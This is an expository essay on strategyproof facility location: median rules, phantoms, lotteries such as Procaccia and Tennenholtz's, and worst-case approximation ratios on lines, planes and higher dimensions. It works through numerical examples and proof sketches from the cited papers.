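|x̄ − m| ≤ (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − m| ≤ (1/n) Σ|xᵢ − x̄| ≤ √((1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

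The first step holds because distances to the left and right of *m* partly cancel in the mean, but not in a sum of absolute values. The second holds because no place has a smaller total distance than the median, and the third because an average is never larger than the root of the average square. Squaring both ends and multiplying by *n* shows that n(m − x̄)², the increase in the sum of squares from choosing *m* instead of the mean, is at most the lowest possible sum of squares.

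The two places differ because the median depends only on which side of it each user is, and the mean also depends on how far out she is. If the user at 10 moved to 100, the mean would rise from 4.4 to 22.4 and the median would stay at 4. To follow the mean more closely, a planner has to let the facility's location depend on reported distances, which users can exaggerate.

Feldman and Wilf prove that 2 is the limit with an example. Suppose half of the users are at 0 and half are at 10. If the facility is at the mean, 5, each user adds a squared distance of 25 to the sum. If it is at either end, half of the users add 100 each, which doubles the total. A rule with a ratio below 2 must therefore place the facility strictly between the two groups, say at 6. Now suppose the second group is really at 6. By the same reasoning, the rule must place the facility strictly between 0 and 6. If the users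 at 6 then change their reports to 10 one after another, the facility ends up at 6. At least one change must have brought it closer to 6, so the user who made that change gained by lying.

A lottery can reduce the ratio to 1.5. Random dictatorship alone doesn't help, because its average sum of squares is exactly twice the lowest possible for every set of locations. For the five users it is (166 + 127 + 70 + 103 + 226)/5 = 138.4. Feldman and Wilf toss a fair coin to choose between random dictatorship and the mean, which keeps the lottery strategyproof in expectation. The expected sum of squares is then halfway between one and two times the lowest possible, or 103.8 for the five users.

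No lottery that is strategyproof in expectation can guarantee less than 1.5. To prove this, Feldman and Wilf put half of the users at one point and half 4 units to the right, and then slide both groups along the line in equal steps. If a lottery stayed below 1.5 by a fixed margin at every position, it could be strategyproof only if the average distance between the facility and a point near one group shrank by a fixed amount with each step. After enough steps this distance would be negative, which is impossible.

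The coin toss has the better guarantee, but most planners should probably prefer the median. The coin toss always has a cost 50 per cent higher than the mean's. The median's cost is that high only if the median is over 0.7 standard deviations from the mean, which requires very lopsided locations. If many users live near one end of a long road and their numbers thin out exponentially towards the other, the median's cost is only about 9 per cent higher than the mean's.

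The coin toss also stops being truthful if the user at 10, like the planner, judges trips by squared distance and wants a low average. Her best report is then about 14.7 if the others are honest. Under the median, she would still report 10.

On a road with known ends, phantoms can prevent the median's largest losses. If three users are at 0 and two at 10, the median is 0 and the squared distances add up to 200. With phantoms at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the facility goes to the mean, 4, and the sum is 120. Jennings and colleagues compared all deterministic strategyproof rules that treat users alike and can place the facility anywhere on the road. Among these rules, evenly spaced phantoms minimise the largest possible sum of squares, and also the expected sum if users are independently and uniformly spread along the road. For other known distributions, the planner puts the *k*-th phantom at the point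 that equals the expected mean when *k* users are to its right and the rest are to its left.

Renault and Trannoy's formula uses these same evenly spaced phantoms. A planner who announces that the facility will go at the mean of the reported locations, and lets users exaggerate anywhere between the ends of the road, therefore builds at the same place as under the best truthful rule.

Evenly spaced phantoms do badly, however, on the approximation ratio. With four users at 0 and one at 2, they put the facility at 2, where the sum of squares is 16. The lowest possible sum is 3.2, so the ratio is 5, while the median would give a sum of 4. By this measure, the result is worse than the median's 200 instead of 120, although the sum exceeds the minimum by only 12.8 rather than 80.

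*Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) treats squared distances as one case of a more general cost. For a facility at y and users at xᵢ, the cost is (Σ|y − xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), which is the social cost for p = 1 and the root of the sum of squares for p = 2. As *p* grows, it approaches the maximum cost. The median's ratio is 2^(1−1/p), and no deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower one. Its worst-case loss is therefore zero for p = 1, 41 per cent for p = 2, and close to 100 per cent for very large *p*. *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) proves that for p = 2 the coin toss loses at most 21 per cent in any number of dimensions.

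### Users with more than one good place

Suppose the user who lives at 10 works at 0 and cares only about the distance from the facility to her home or office, whichever is nearer. If she reports her home, the facility goes to 4, which is 4 away from her office. If she reports 0, the sorted reports are 0, 0, 1, 4 and 7, and the facility goes to 1, which is only 1 away from her office. The median is no longer strategyproof, because moving the facility away from her home can bring it closer to her office.

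Some preferences with several peaks still allow truthful rules. Saporiti (2007), in *Strategic voting on single-crossing domains*, studied voters who can be lined up so that whenever one prefers the higher of two options, everyone after her does too. Preferences over tax rates may fit this pattern if poorer voters want higher taxes. For such voters, the only strategyproof rules that treat everyone alike and follow unanimous wishes are medians with all their phantoms at the two ends of the scale. A planner can therefore pick any percentile of the voters' top choices but can't favor a default option in the middle.

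Even fewer rules make lying pointless if some users want the facility near them and others want it far away. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) proves that every strategyproof rule then has two steps. The planner first narrows the options to at most two places using the reports of users who want the facility near them, then chooses between those places using the reports of the others.

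### Users who are unsure where they are

A resident may know which block she would like a school to be on, but not which spot on the block. Menon and Larson model this by assuming that each user knows only an interval of length at most δ that contains her favourite point. She reports an interval, and the planner chooses a point to build on along a road of length *B*.

Suppose first that an honest report must be best for a user wherever in her interval her favourite point is. Then no deterministic rule has a better guarantee than ignoring the reports and building at the middle of the road. Take two overlapping intervals, and suppose that the facility goes to *p* if a user reports one and to *p′* if she reports the other. Whichever interval is hers, her favourite point could be anywhere in the overlap, so every point there must be equally far from *p* and *p′*. But only one point on the road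 can be equally far from two different places, so *p* and *p′* must be the same. A chain of short overlapping intervals connects one end of the road to the other, so no user can ever move the facility. This holds for any δ above zero.

Menon and Larson then weaken the requirement by assuming that each user chooses the report whose largest possible regret is smallest. Her regret is the extra distance she travels compared with the best she could have achieved had she known her favourite point. Even then, no deterministic rule that treats users alike and can place the facility anywhere makes honesty optimal. But the planner can restrict the facility to a grid of sites δ/2 apart, assign each user the grid site that suits her interval best, and take the median of these sites.

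The planner's regret is the most by which the average distance from the chosen place could exceed the lowest possible average, over all the favourite points that fit the reports. With the grid, it is at most 3δ/4 above the lowest regret that any place could achieve. On a 10-kilometre road with 200-metre blocks, that is 150 metres, compared with 5 kilometres for the fixed site. No deterministic rule with a finite number of possible sites can guarantee less than δ/2, or 100 metres. The planner has to know δ to lay out the grid, so it needs some idea of how unsure people are.

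These difficulties arise because the users in this model cannot say which points in their intervals are more likely. If a user can attach probabilities to the points and wants to minimise her expected distance to the facility, her preferences are single-peaked again. Her expected distance is lowest at the median of her probability distribution and never falls as the facility moves away from it in either direction. Each user can then report her own median, and placing the facility at the median of the reports is strategyproof. This location may not quite minimise the expected total distance, because the planner learns only one point from each user and not how unsure she is about it.

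## What does truthfulness cost when the planner wants to protect the farthest user?

On a line, placing the facility at the median of users' reported locations keeps reports truthful and minimizes total distance. If the planner wants to protect the farthest user instead, ensuring truthful reports can mean accepting a maximum distance longer than the shortest possible. The right aim depends on the facility. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) recommends minimizing total distance for a library and maximum distance for a fire station.

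Placing the facility halfway between the outermost users minimises the maximum cost but is not strategyproof. If the users are at 0, 1, 4, 7 and 10, each can bring the facility to her own location by falsely reporting −10, −8, −2, 14 and 20 respectively.

### Rules without a lottery

Any site between the two outermost users leaves the farthest user at most twice as far away as the optimal site would. If the outermost users are 10 apart, nobody is more than 10 away from such a site, and every possible site leaves at least one of them 5 or more away. Building at the leftmost report meets this bound, as do the median and all of Moulin's rules with n − 1 phantoms, because the sites they choose are never outside the outermost users.

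No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove this by starting with two users at 0 and 10. Suppose the rule places the facility at 6. (The same argument works for any other point at or to the right of 5, and its mirror image works for points to the left.) Now suppose the second user is really at 6. The best site is then 3, which is 3 away from both users. Placing the facility at 0, at 6 or outside that interval leaves someone at least 6 away, so a rule with a ratio below 2 must place it strictly between 0 and 6. But then the user at 6 can report 10 and bring the facility to her own location, so the rule is not strategyproof. With more than two users, the proof puts all the others at 5.

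Many rules have a ratio of 2, so the ratio doesn't help a planner choose among them. On a road from 0 to 10, the median can leave the farthest user 5 further away than necessary, for instance with three users at 0 and two at 10. Adding four phantoms at 5 limits this excess to 2.5. If there are users on both sides of 5, the rule builds at 5, and the best location, halfway between the outermost users, is between 2.5 and 7.5. If all users are on one side, the rule builds at the user nearest 5. The users are then at most 5 apart, so the excess is at most 2.5.

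### A lottery over three places

Procaccia and Tennenholtz get the ratio below 2 with a lottery. The planner builds at the leftmost report with probability 1/4, at the rightmost with probability 1/4, and halfway between them with probability 1/2. For the five users, the maximum distance is 10 if the facility is at either end and 5 if it is in the middle, so the expected maximum is 7.5. That is 1.5 times the optimum, and the ratio is the same for every set of locations unless all users are in one place.

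Suppose the user at 10 reports 20. Half of the time the planner builds at the midpoint of the two extreme reports, which is now 5 units closer to her. A quarter of the time it builds at her own report, which is now 10 units away from her. The gain and loss cancel, so her average distance is 5 whether she reports 10 or 20. If she reports 8 instead, both places move away from her and her average distance rises to 6.

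The lottery is strategyproof only in expectation, because a user who knew that the draw would select the halfway point would still lie. Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* that Procaccia and Tennenholtz also showed that no universally strategyproof lottery can guarantee a constant below 2.

The lottery also resists lies by groups. A group gains nothing by only pushing the outermost reports further apart, and it can pull both inwards only if the leftmost and rightmost users are members. If the leftmost report moves in by *a* and the rightmost by *b*, the average distance changes by (a − b)/2 for the leftmost user and by (b − a)/2 for the rightmost, so they cannot both gain. They can still help the others. If the user at 0 reports 1 and the user at 10 reports 9, their own average distances stay at 5, while those of the other three users fall by 0.5 each. The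 lottery is therefore not group-strategyproof in the stricter sense, which also rules out lies that help some members and harm none.

A ratio of 1.5 is the best that any truthful lottery can guarantee on a line, and later proofs in the plane are modeled on the proof of this bound. Suppose again that the users are at 0 and 10. Wherever the facility lands, its distances from the two users add up to at least 10, so one of them, say the user at 10, is on average at least 5 away. Now suppose that user is at 20 instead. The facility's average distance from the point 10 must still be at least 5, because otherwise a user who is truly at 10 would gain by reporting 20. The best site is now 10, which is 10 away from both users. For any other site, the farther user's distance is 10 plus the facility's distance from the point 10, so it averages at least 15, against an optimum of 10.

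On average, the lottery leaves the farthest user 50 per cent farther away than the optimal location would, even in towns where a simpler rule, the median, does better. For the five users, the median leaves the farthest user 6 away, compared with the lottery's average of 7.5. The median is better whenever it lies in the middle half of the stretch between the outermost users. The lottery is better when most users live near one end.

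### The expected maximum and the maximum expected distance

The figure of 7.5 is the expected maximum distance, which is the farthest user's distance in each draw, averaged over the draws. But the farthest user depends on the draw. The user at 10 is farthest when the facility is at 0, and the user at 0 is farthest when it is at 10. Barak and Talgam-Cohen propose averaging each user's distance over the draws first and then taking the highest average. This maximum expected distance never exceeds the expected maximum.

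By this measure, requiring truthfulness on a line does not worsen the result. If the planner tosses a fair coin between the leftmost and rightmost reports, each of the five users is 5 away on average, because her distances from 0 and 10 add up to 10. No rule can do better, since the two end users' average distances always add up to at least 10.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery also reaches this optimum. Each end user's expected distance from the facility is 10/4 + 5/2 = 5, and everyone between them has a shorter expected distance. The table gives both measures for the five users, along with each rule's worst ratio over all possible towns.

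| Rule | Expected maximum | Worst ratio | Maximum expected distance | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Leftmost report | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Fair coin between the ends | 10 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Ends 1/4 each, halfway point 1/2 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 |

Unlike the three-place lottery, the fair coin is universally strategyproof, because building at the leftmost report and building at the rightmost are both strategyproof rules. Its disadvantage is that somebody always ends up 10 away.

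For a fire station, the expected maximum seems the better measure. The station stays where it is, so a household 10 kilometres away is not helped by the fact that a different draw would have put the station closer. A mobile clinic whose site is redrawn every week is different, because over a year each user's average distance is close to her expected distance.

### Lotteries in the plane

In the plane, the best site is the centre of the smallest circle that contains all the users. Always building at the same user's reported location still gives a ratio of 2, because two users inside the circle are at most two radii apart. No deterministic strategyproof rule has a lower ratio.

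The lottery over three places does not carry over directly to the plane, where there is no leftmost or rightmost report. The usual substitute is the Centroid mechanism, which applies Feldman and Wilf's coin toss between the mean and a randomly drawn user's report to the plane. Barak and Talgam-Cohen credit its ratio, 2 − 1/n, to Tang, Yu and Zhao's *Characterization of Group-Strategyproof Mechanisms for Facility Location in Strictly Convex Space* (2020).

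To derive the upper bound, let the smallest circle around the users have radius 1. If the planner builds at a user's location, everyone is at most 2 away. If it builds at the mean, a user's distance is at most the average of her distances to all *n* users. Her distance to herself is 0 and the others are at most 2, so this average is at most 2(*n* − 1)/*n*. Averaging the bounds for the two cases gives 2 − 1/*n*. The bound is exact if all users but one are in the same place.

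The Centroid mechanism's guarantee is 1.8 for five users but 1.99 for a hundred, hardly better than always building at one user's location. *Strategic Facility Location in Euclidean Spaces* (Nguyễn, Perotin and Simon, 2026) improves on it slightly. The planner draws the smallest rectangle around the reports, with sides running north–south and east–west, and builds at its centre with probability 2/(n + 2) and at each user's report with probability 1/(n + 2). A lie of length *s* moves the centre by at most s/2, which gains the liar at most s/(n + 2) on average. She loses s if the planner builds at her own report, which is also s/(n + 2) on average, so lying doesn't help her. The ratio is at most 2 − 1.59/(n + 2), which is better than the Centroid mechanism's from four users on but still 1.984 for a hundred.

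If the lottery must also resist groups of users who lie together, even these small gains disappear. Tang and colleagues studied lotteries that build at the reported location when all users report the same one, and that shift with the reports when every report shifts by the same amount. They proved that in two or more dimensions, such a lottery is group-strategyproof only if it always builds on the segment between the reports of two fixed users. If those two are in the same place and a third user is elsewhere, the facility goes to the pair, and the third user is twice as far away as necessary. The ratio is therefore at least 2 with three or more users, although on a line a group-strategyproof lottery achieves 1.5.

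A planner who also wants to keep total distance low can take the median separately in each coordinate. In many dimensions, however, the distance to the farthest user can then be up to 2.41 times the minimum possible. Barak and Talgam-Cohen proved that rotating the axes at random before taking the medians lowers this ratio to 2 in any number of dimensions.

They also found a lottery for the plane that keeps the maximum expected distance to at most 1.598 times the optimum. The planner rotates the axes at random, draws the smallest rectangle along those axes that contains every reported location, and builds at a random corner. Without the rotation, the ratio is 1.618. For example, suppose four users are 1 kilometre north, south, east and west of a central point. Each user is 1 kilometre from two of the rectangle's corners and √5 kilometres from the other two, an average of 1.618. But whichever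 corner the planner picks, some user is √5 ≈ 2.24 kilometres away, compared with 2 kilometres if the planner had built at one user's home. The rule is therefore a poor choice for a planner who cares about the expected maximum distance.

### Why lotteries cannot do much better

Until 2026, the best proven lower bound in the plane was 1.118, so nobody knew whether a lottery could achieve 1.5 or less. Gomes, Klumper and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Improved Lower Bounds and Output Augmentation for Facility Location Mechanisms*, using a lemma about users who share a location to raise the bound to 1.577.

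Suppose *k* users are all at the point *u*. Under a lottery that is strategyproof in expectation, they cannot reduce the facility's average distance from *u*, even if they all lie at once. To prove this, suppose they change their reports one at a time. Each change is a lie by a single user whose true location is *u*, so it cannot reduce the average distance, whatever the others have reported. The average distance after all *k* changes is therefore at least what it was at the start.

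This lemma allows a proof to move a whole group of users at once. Gomes and colleagues place a third of the users at each corner of an equilateral triangle. If each corner is 10 kilometres from the centre, the sides are 17.3 kilometres long. The total distance to the three corners is smallest at the centre, where it is 30 kilometres. So under any lottery, at least one corner is on average 10 kilometres or more from the facility.

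Now the users at that corner spread out evenly around a circle of radius 17.3 kilometres centred on it, which also passes through the other two corners. By the lemma, the facility is still on average at least 10 kilometres from the corner they left. But that corner is now the best site, because every user is 17.3 kilometres from it. Wherever the facility is, some user is almost exactly on the opposite side of the circle, and her distance to the facility is about 17.3 kilometres plus the distance between the facility and the corner. The expected maximum distance is therefore at least about 27.3 kilometres, or about 1.577 times the optimum.

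The circle argument needs many users to give a high limit. The limit is only 1.155 with six users and passes 1.5 at fifteen. A separate proof gives a limit of 1.277 whenever there are three or more users.

In *d* dimensions, the triangle becomes a simplex, a figure with *d* + 1 corners that are all equally far apart, and the limit is 1 + √(*d*/(2(*d* + 1))). The limit is 1.5 on a line, as in Procaccia and Tennenholtz's proof, and 1.612 in three dimensions, and it approaches 1.707 as *d* grows. Gomes and colleagues note that no other starting figure would give a higher limit with this method.

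Nguyễn and colleagues raised the limit by adding a step. They start with half of the users at a point O and half at a point A, 10 kilometres away. One of the two points, say O, is on average at least 5 kilometres from the facility. The users at O then move to two new points that form an equilateral triangle with A, centred on O. By the lemma, the facility is still at least 5 kilometres from the centre on average. Its average distance to at least one corner is therefore at least 10.49 kilometres, rather than 10. Spreading the users at that corner over a circle as before gives a limit of (17.32 + 10.49)/17.32 ≈ 1.605. Barak and Talgam-Cohen found the same limit independently. It is higher than the 1.598 of their random corners, so in the plane, too, the expected maximum is harder to keep low than the maximum expected distance.

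*Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (Hastings and Ivkov, 2026) proves that no truthful lottery can guarantee a constant approximation ratio below 2 in all dimensions. The simplest version of the proof repeatedly splits crowds of users. Two crowds start 1 unit on either side of a centre, so one of them is on average at least 1 unit from the facility. That crowd splits into equal groups, one for each direction along many new axes at right angles to all those used so far, and each group moves 1 unit in its direction. By Pythagoras, this adds nearly 1 to the squared distance between the facility and at least one of the new groups. That group splits next, and after *T* rounds the latest crowd is about √T from the facility on average.

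The users stay much closer together. The splitting crowd follows the edges of a *T*-dimensional cube from one corner to the opposite corner. Every corner is half a diagonal, or about √T/2, from the center, and the groups left behind are only slightly further from it. A planner who knew the true locations could build at the center, so the ratio is close to 2.

In the final version, the limit is 2 minus the sum of two terms, one that shrinks exponentially with √d and one of order n^(−2/(d−1)). Hastings and Ivkov developed the proof in conversation with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. They suggested moving blocks of users who share a location, and the model eventually produced a limit that approaches 2. They improved it by hand, and the model then found the exponential term. Nguyễn and colleagues proved a similar theorem at about the same time, as did Barak and Talgam-Cohen, whose theorem also covers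 the maximum expected distance.

More than three dimensions matter only if a "location" is a preference, such as a resident's ideal town budget with many separate items. Even then, we can learn little from the theorem about towns of ordinary size. In 11 dimensions, if the constant in front of the second term is 1, that term doesn't fall to 0.01 until there are ten billion users. For ordinary maps, the best possible ratio in a large town is between 1.605 and 2, and Hastings and Ivkov leave open whether it is 2.

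### Two users and a square

With only two users, a truthful lottery can do better in the plane than on the line. The best site is halfway between the users, and Balkanski, Gkatzelis and Shahkarami had conjectured that a good lottery should build only on the line through both of them, which would make 1.5 the best achievable ratio. Gomes and colleagues and Nguyễn and colleagues both disproved this with the same lottery. The planner treats the two reported locations as opposite corners of a square and tosses a fair coin to choose which of the other two corners to build on.

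If the users are at (0, 0) and (10, 0), the facility goes to (5, 5) or (5, −5). Each point is √50 ≈ 7.07 from both users. The optimal location, (5, 0), is 5 from both users, so the ratio is √2 ≈ 1.414.

If the user at (10, 0) exaggerates and reports (20, 0), the square grows and she is 10 away from either corner. If she lies sideways and reports (10, 10), her average distance is still 7.07, because the two possible sites are her own home and (0, 10), which is 14.14 away.

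Nguyễn and colleagues prove that a user can't shorten her average distance to the facility by lying. Let *p* and *q* be the two possible sites after a lie. Rotating the plane a quarter turn around the other user, at (0, 0), moves *q* to *p* and the liar's home from (10, 0) to (0, 10). The distance from her home to *q* therefore equals the distance from (0, 10) to *p*. Her average distance is then half the length of a path from (10, 0) through *p* to (0, 10). The straight line between those endpoints is 14.14 long, so her average distance is at least 7.07.

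Users may not welcome the square lottery. When two users are 10 apart, the Centroid mechanism gives an expected maximum distance of 7.5 and an average distance of 5 for each user. The square lottery lowers the expected maximum by 6 per cent but raises each user's average distance by 41 per cent. It makes sense mainly if the planner has to keep everybody within some limit, because the Centroid mechanism leaves one user 10 away half of the time.

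### Building away from the road

If the users live along a road but the facility can stand beside it, the planner can keep the farthest user's distance within √2 times the optimum without a lottery, for any number of users. Gomes and colleagues give the example of a radio antenna serving subscribers along a road. The planner finds the midpoint between the outermost reports and builds directly out from it, at a distance from the road equal to half the distance between those reports. For the five users, that is the point (5, 5). The users at 0 and 10 are 7.07 away, and the others are closer.

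Let *L* and *R* be the outermost reports. A user at *x* then has a squared distance from the facility of

((x − L)² + (x − R)²)/2.

She wants *L* and *R* to be as close to her as possible. If she is between the other users, a lie can only push *L* or *R* further from her. If she is at one end, an honest report puts that end at her location, and she can't bring the other end closer. For example, if the user at 10 reports 20, the facility moves to (10, 10), level with her home but 10 away from it.

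The distance from the road works like a payment that nobody receives. It leaves every user farther from the facility than they would be on average under Procaccia and Tennenholtz's lottery. The five users are 7.07, 6.40, 5.10, 5.39 and 7.07 away from the point (5, 5), compared with averages of 5, 4.5, 3, 3.5 and 5 under the lottery. The planner must also be able to commit to building off the road. Once it has the honest reports, it could bring the facility closer to everyone by building on the road, and users who expect that will exaggerate again.

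Gomes and colleagues proved that no deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below √2 in this setting. Their proof places one user at 0 and the other at *x*, with the facility at (u, v), where *u* and *v* depend on *x*. The second user's squared distance from the facility is D(x) = (x − u)² + v². Strategyproofness requires D′(x) = 2(x − u) at almost every *x*, because otherwise a user could gain by reporting a point slightly to one side of her location. If the ratio is λ, neither user is more than λx/2 from the facility. Combining this bound for the first user with the slope shows that D(x)/x grows at a rate of at least 1 − λ²/4, so D(x) ≥ (1 − λ²/4)x². But D(x) is also at most λ²x²/4, so λ must be at least √2.

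For lotteries, the matching limit depends on further assumptions. Nguyễn and colleagues proved that no lottery can do better than √2, either for two users in the plane or for users on a line with the facility beside it, provided that the lottery is invariant under translations, rotations and scalings. This means that shifting, rotating or scaling all the reports does the same to the possible sites.

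The proof uses this to predict that when one of two users exaggerates slightly, the whole lottery stretches by the same factor. For each possible site, it then adds the distance to the farther user and a correction that is positive where slight exaggerations would bring the facility closer. For users 10 apart, this sum is at least 7.07 at every site. Under a truthful lottery, the correction is zero or negative on average, so the farther user's average distance is also at least 7.07.

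The theorem does not cover lotteries that favour a plot the town already owns or that depend on compass directions, because they break these assumptions. For two users in the plane, the best limit without the assumptions is still 1.118.

The same idea works when users are on a plane and the facility can be above it, as with a drone serving people on the ground. The planner finds the smallest rectangle with north–south and east–west sides that contains all the reported locations, then places the drone above its centre at a height of half its diagonal. This rule is strategyproof and has a ratio of √3 ≈ 1.73, compared with 2 for the best deterministic rule on the ground. When users are in *d* dimensions and the facility can use one more, the ratio is √(d + 1), so when *d* is 3 or more, the ratio is no better than that of always building at one user's location.

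Nguyễn and colleagues have another rule whose ratio stays below 2 in any dimension. It raises the facility above the mean of the reports by their standard deviation. With n users, its ratio is 2√((n − 1)/n), which is 1.63 for three users and 1.99 for a hundred.

Gomes and colleagues again use a lottery when the towns lie along a circular coast and the platform can stand at sea. They find the shortest arc that contains all the reported locations, then build at one of its ends or at the midpoint of the straight line between the ends. The odds depend on the arc's length. They are close to those of the three-place lottery on a line when the arc is short, and the platform always goes to the midpoint when the towns span a semicircle. The ratio is 1.5, and no group of towns can lie so that every member gains on average.

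## What changes in the plane and on networks?

When everyone lives along one road, placing the facility at the middle user's location minimizes total distance and gives no one a reason to lie. Users spread across a town or around a ring road have no single left-to-right order, so there is no clear middle user. In both cases, a rule that keeps reports truthful can't always minimize total distance.

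### Why users can manipulate the best point

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to the users. If each user pulled the facility towards herself with the same force, however far away she was, the facility would settle there. With three users, the geometric median is the point from which they appear 120 degrees apart, unless one corner of their triangle has an angle of 120 degrees or more. In that case, the facility goes to the user at that corner.

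Since distance does not affect the force, a user gains nothing by reporting a point further out in the same direction from the facility, but she can gain by changing the direction of her pull. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) give an example with three users in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*. Suppose the first is at (0, 0), the second is at (0, 10), and the third is so far east that she pulls due east wherever the facility is. If all are honest, the facility goes to (2.9, 5), which is 5.8 from the second user. If the second user instead reports (0, 15), she pulls more steeply north, and the facility moves to (4.3, 7.5), which is 5 from her true location.

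El-Mhamdi and colleagues also prove that no fixed factor limits how much a user can gain by lying. If the other users live almost on one line, a single user can shift the facility easily along the line but hardly at all across it. A user in one of a few precise spots can get many times closer to the facility by reporting a point nearer to the line. When many users' locations are drawn independently from a smooth distribution, the possible gain is very likely to stay below a fixed factor. But the proof of this limit assumes at least five dimensions, so it suits maps less well than the machine-learning systems that motivated the paper, which combine long lists of numbers from many users.

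### One median for each axis

The planner can instead build at the coordinate-wise median, the point given by the median of the users' east–west coordinates and the median of their north–south coordinates.

The coordinate-wise median is strategyproof, as Song (2026) shows in *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*. Suppose the number of users is odd and all reports except one are fixed. On the east–west axis, the two middle fixed reports form the ends of an interval. If the last user reports a coordinate inside this interval, the median is the coordinate she reports. If she reports one outside it, the median is the nearer end. An honest report therefore brings the facility's east–west coordinate as close as possible to her true one. The same is true from north to south. Her distance to the facility is the square root of the sum of the two squared differences,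 so honesty minimises it. The proof also works for an even number of users if the planner always takes the lower of the two middle values.

This rule can make the total distance longer than necessary. Suppose 50 users are at (10, 0), 50 are at (0, 10) and one is at (0, 0). Both medians are 0, so the rule places the facility at (0, 0) and the total distance is 1,000. Placing it at (5, 5) would reduce the total to about 714. The ratio is 1.40, and it approaches √2 ≈ 1.414 as the two groups grow.

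It can never exceed √2. To prove this, define the street distance between two points as the distance along streets that run parallel to the axes. It is at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times as long. The coordinate-wise median minimises total street distance, because each of its coordinates minimises one part of the sum. So if *m* is the coordinate-wise median and *g* the geometric median,

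total straight distance to *m* ≤ total street distance to *m* ≤ total street distance to *g* ≤ √2 · total straight distance to *g*.

*Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) gives the exact worst-case ratio of the mechanism's total distance to the minimum for an odd number of users, n. The ratio is √2 · √(n² + 1)/(n + 1), which is 1.118 for three users and 1.20 for five. The worst case for three users occurs when one lives 2 kilometres west of a crossroads, another 2 kilometres east of it and the third 1 kilometre north of it. The mechanism places the facility at the crossroads, for a total distance of 5 kilometres, whereas placing it at the northern user's home would give 4.47 kilometres.

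Goel and Hann-Caruthers also proved that, for an odd number of users, no other deterministic strategyproof rule that treats users alike has a lower ratio. A rule that sometimes builds elsewhere when all users report the same point has an infinite ratio, because the lowest possible total is then zero. An older theorem of Peters, van der Stel and Storcken shows that every remaining rule is a coordinate-wise median with n − 1 phantoms, on some pair of perpendicular axes. For any such phantoms, Goel and Hann-Caruthers shift or reflect the plain median's worst town until the rule does at least as badly on it as the plain median does. Their result does not cover lotteries or rules that give some users more say than others.

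Unlike the median on a line, the coordinate-wise median does not stop groups from gaining by lying together. If everyone in the two large groups in the town of 101 users reports (5, 5), the facility moves there, and each of these users is 7.07 away instead of 10. Preventing this can greatly increase the total distance. Under the theorem of Tang and colleagues on lotteries that resist group lying, the facility must always lie between the reports of two fixed users. If those two are in one place and 98 others are in another, the total distance is 49 times the lowest possible.

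### Turning the axes at random

The loss in the town of 101 users comes from the direction of the axes. If the planner rotates them by 45 degrees, the coordinate-wise median of the same reports is (5, 5). But a fixed rotation doesn't improve the guarantee, because rotating the town by the same angle restores the loss. Goel and Hann-Caruthers suggested rotating the axes by a random angle, but thought the ratio would be hard to find.

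Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, presents a lottery over rotated axes, with a short proof. The planner draws an angle between 0 and 90 degrees uniformly at random and rotates the axes by it. The planner then takes the median of the reported locations along each new axis and places the facility at the resulting point. The reports don't affect the angle, and for every angle the rule is an ordinary coordinate-wise median, which is strategyproof. The lottery is therefore universally strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by lying even if they know the angle.

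The ratio follows from the average street distance between two points. If a straight line of length *L* makes an angle *u* with one of the axes, the street distance between its ends is L(|cos u| + |sin u|). Over all angles, this averages

L · (2/π) ∫₀^{π/2} (cos u + sin u) du = (4/π) L ≈ 1.273 L.

Two points 10 kilometres apart in a straight line are between 10 and 14.1 kilometres apart by street, depending on the direction of the streets, with an average of 12.7 over all directions. The first two steps of the proof for fixed axes hold for every angle, so the total straight-line distance to the chosen point is at most the total street distance to the geometric median. Averaged over the angle, that street distance is 4/π times the lowest possible total straight-line distance. The lottery's ratio is therefore at most 4/π, which is below the √2 that fixed axes can reach.

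To show that the ratio is no lower than this, Barak uses a town with two large clusters of equal size, at (10, 0) and (0, 10), and one user far away to the south-west. For almost every angle, the distant user's coordinate lies beyond both clusters on each axis. She therefore determines which cluster supplies the median, and it is the first cluster on one axis and the second on the other. This puts the facility at the corner of a street route between the clusters. One user from each cluster together travel the street distance between the clusters, which averages 18.0 over the angles. If the planner built at either cluster, they would together travel only the straight-line distance, 14.1. If the clusters are large enough, the distant user's own trip hardly affects the total.

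The figure of 4/π, about 1.27, is an average over the random angle of the axes. In this town, an unlucky angle still makes the total distance √2 times the lowest possible. When the number of users is small and odd, the planner has little reason to turn the axes at random. With seven users, for example, fixed axes already guarantee a total distance of at most 1.25 times the lowest possible, by Goel and Hann-Caruthers's formula. Barak's 4/π is the better guarantee from nine users on.

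### Rules that only pick reported locations

Random dictatorship and many other lotteries always build at some user's reported location. Barak proves that no such rule can have a ratio below 4/π (about 1.273) in the plane. Suppose many users live evenly spaced around a circle with a radius of 10 kilometres. A facility at the centre would be 10 kilometres from everyone, but one at any reported location would be close to 12.7 kilometres from the users on average. With only twelve users, the ratio is already 1.266.

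This argument does not involve lying, so it applies even to a planner who knows where everyone lives. To do better than 4/π, a rule must sometimes place the facility at a location nobody reported.

It is unknown whether any truthful lottery beats it. None of these papers proves a lower bound for all truthful lotteries in the plane when the aim is a low total distance, and Gomes and colleagues still described the best ratio in higher dimensions as open in July 2026. For the maximum distance, they proved that no truthful lottery in the plane can guarantee a ratio below 1.577, and Nguyễn and colleagues raised this lower bound to 1.605.

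### More than two dimensions

In *d* dimensions, a street distance can be up to √d times the straight-line distance, so the proof for fixed axes gives a ratio of at most √d. If a "location" is a list of 100 budget items, the bound is 10. Researchers generally believed that the true ratio also grew like √d.

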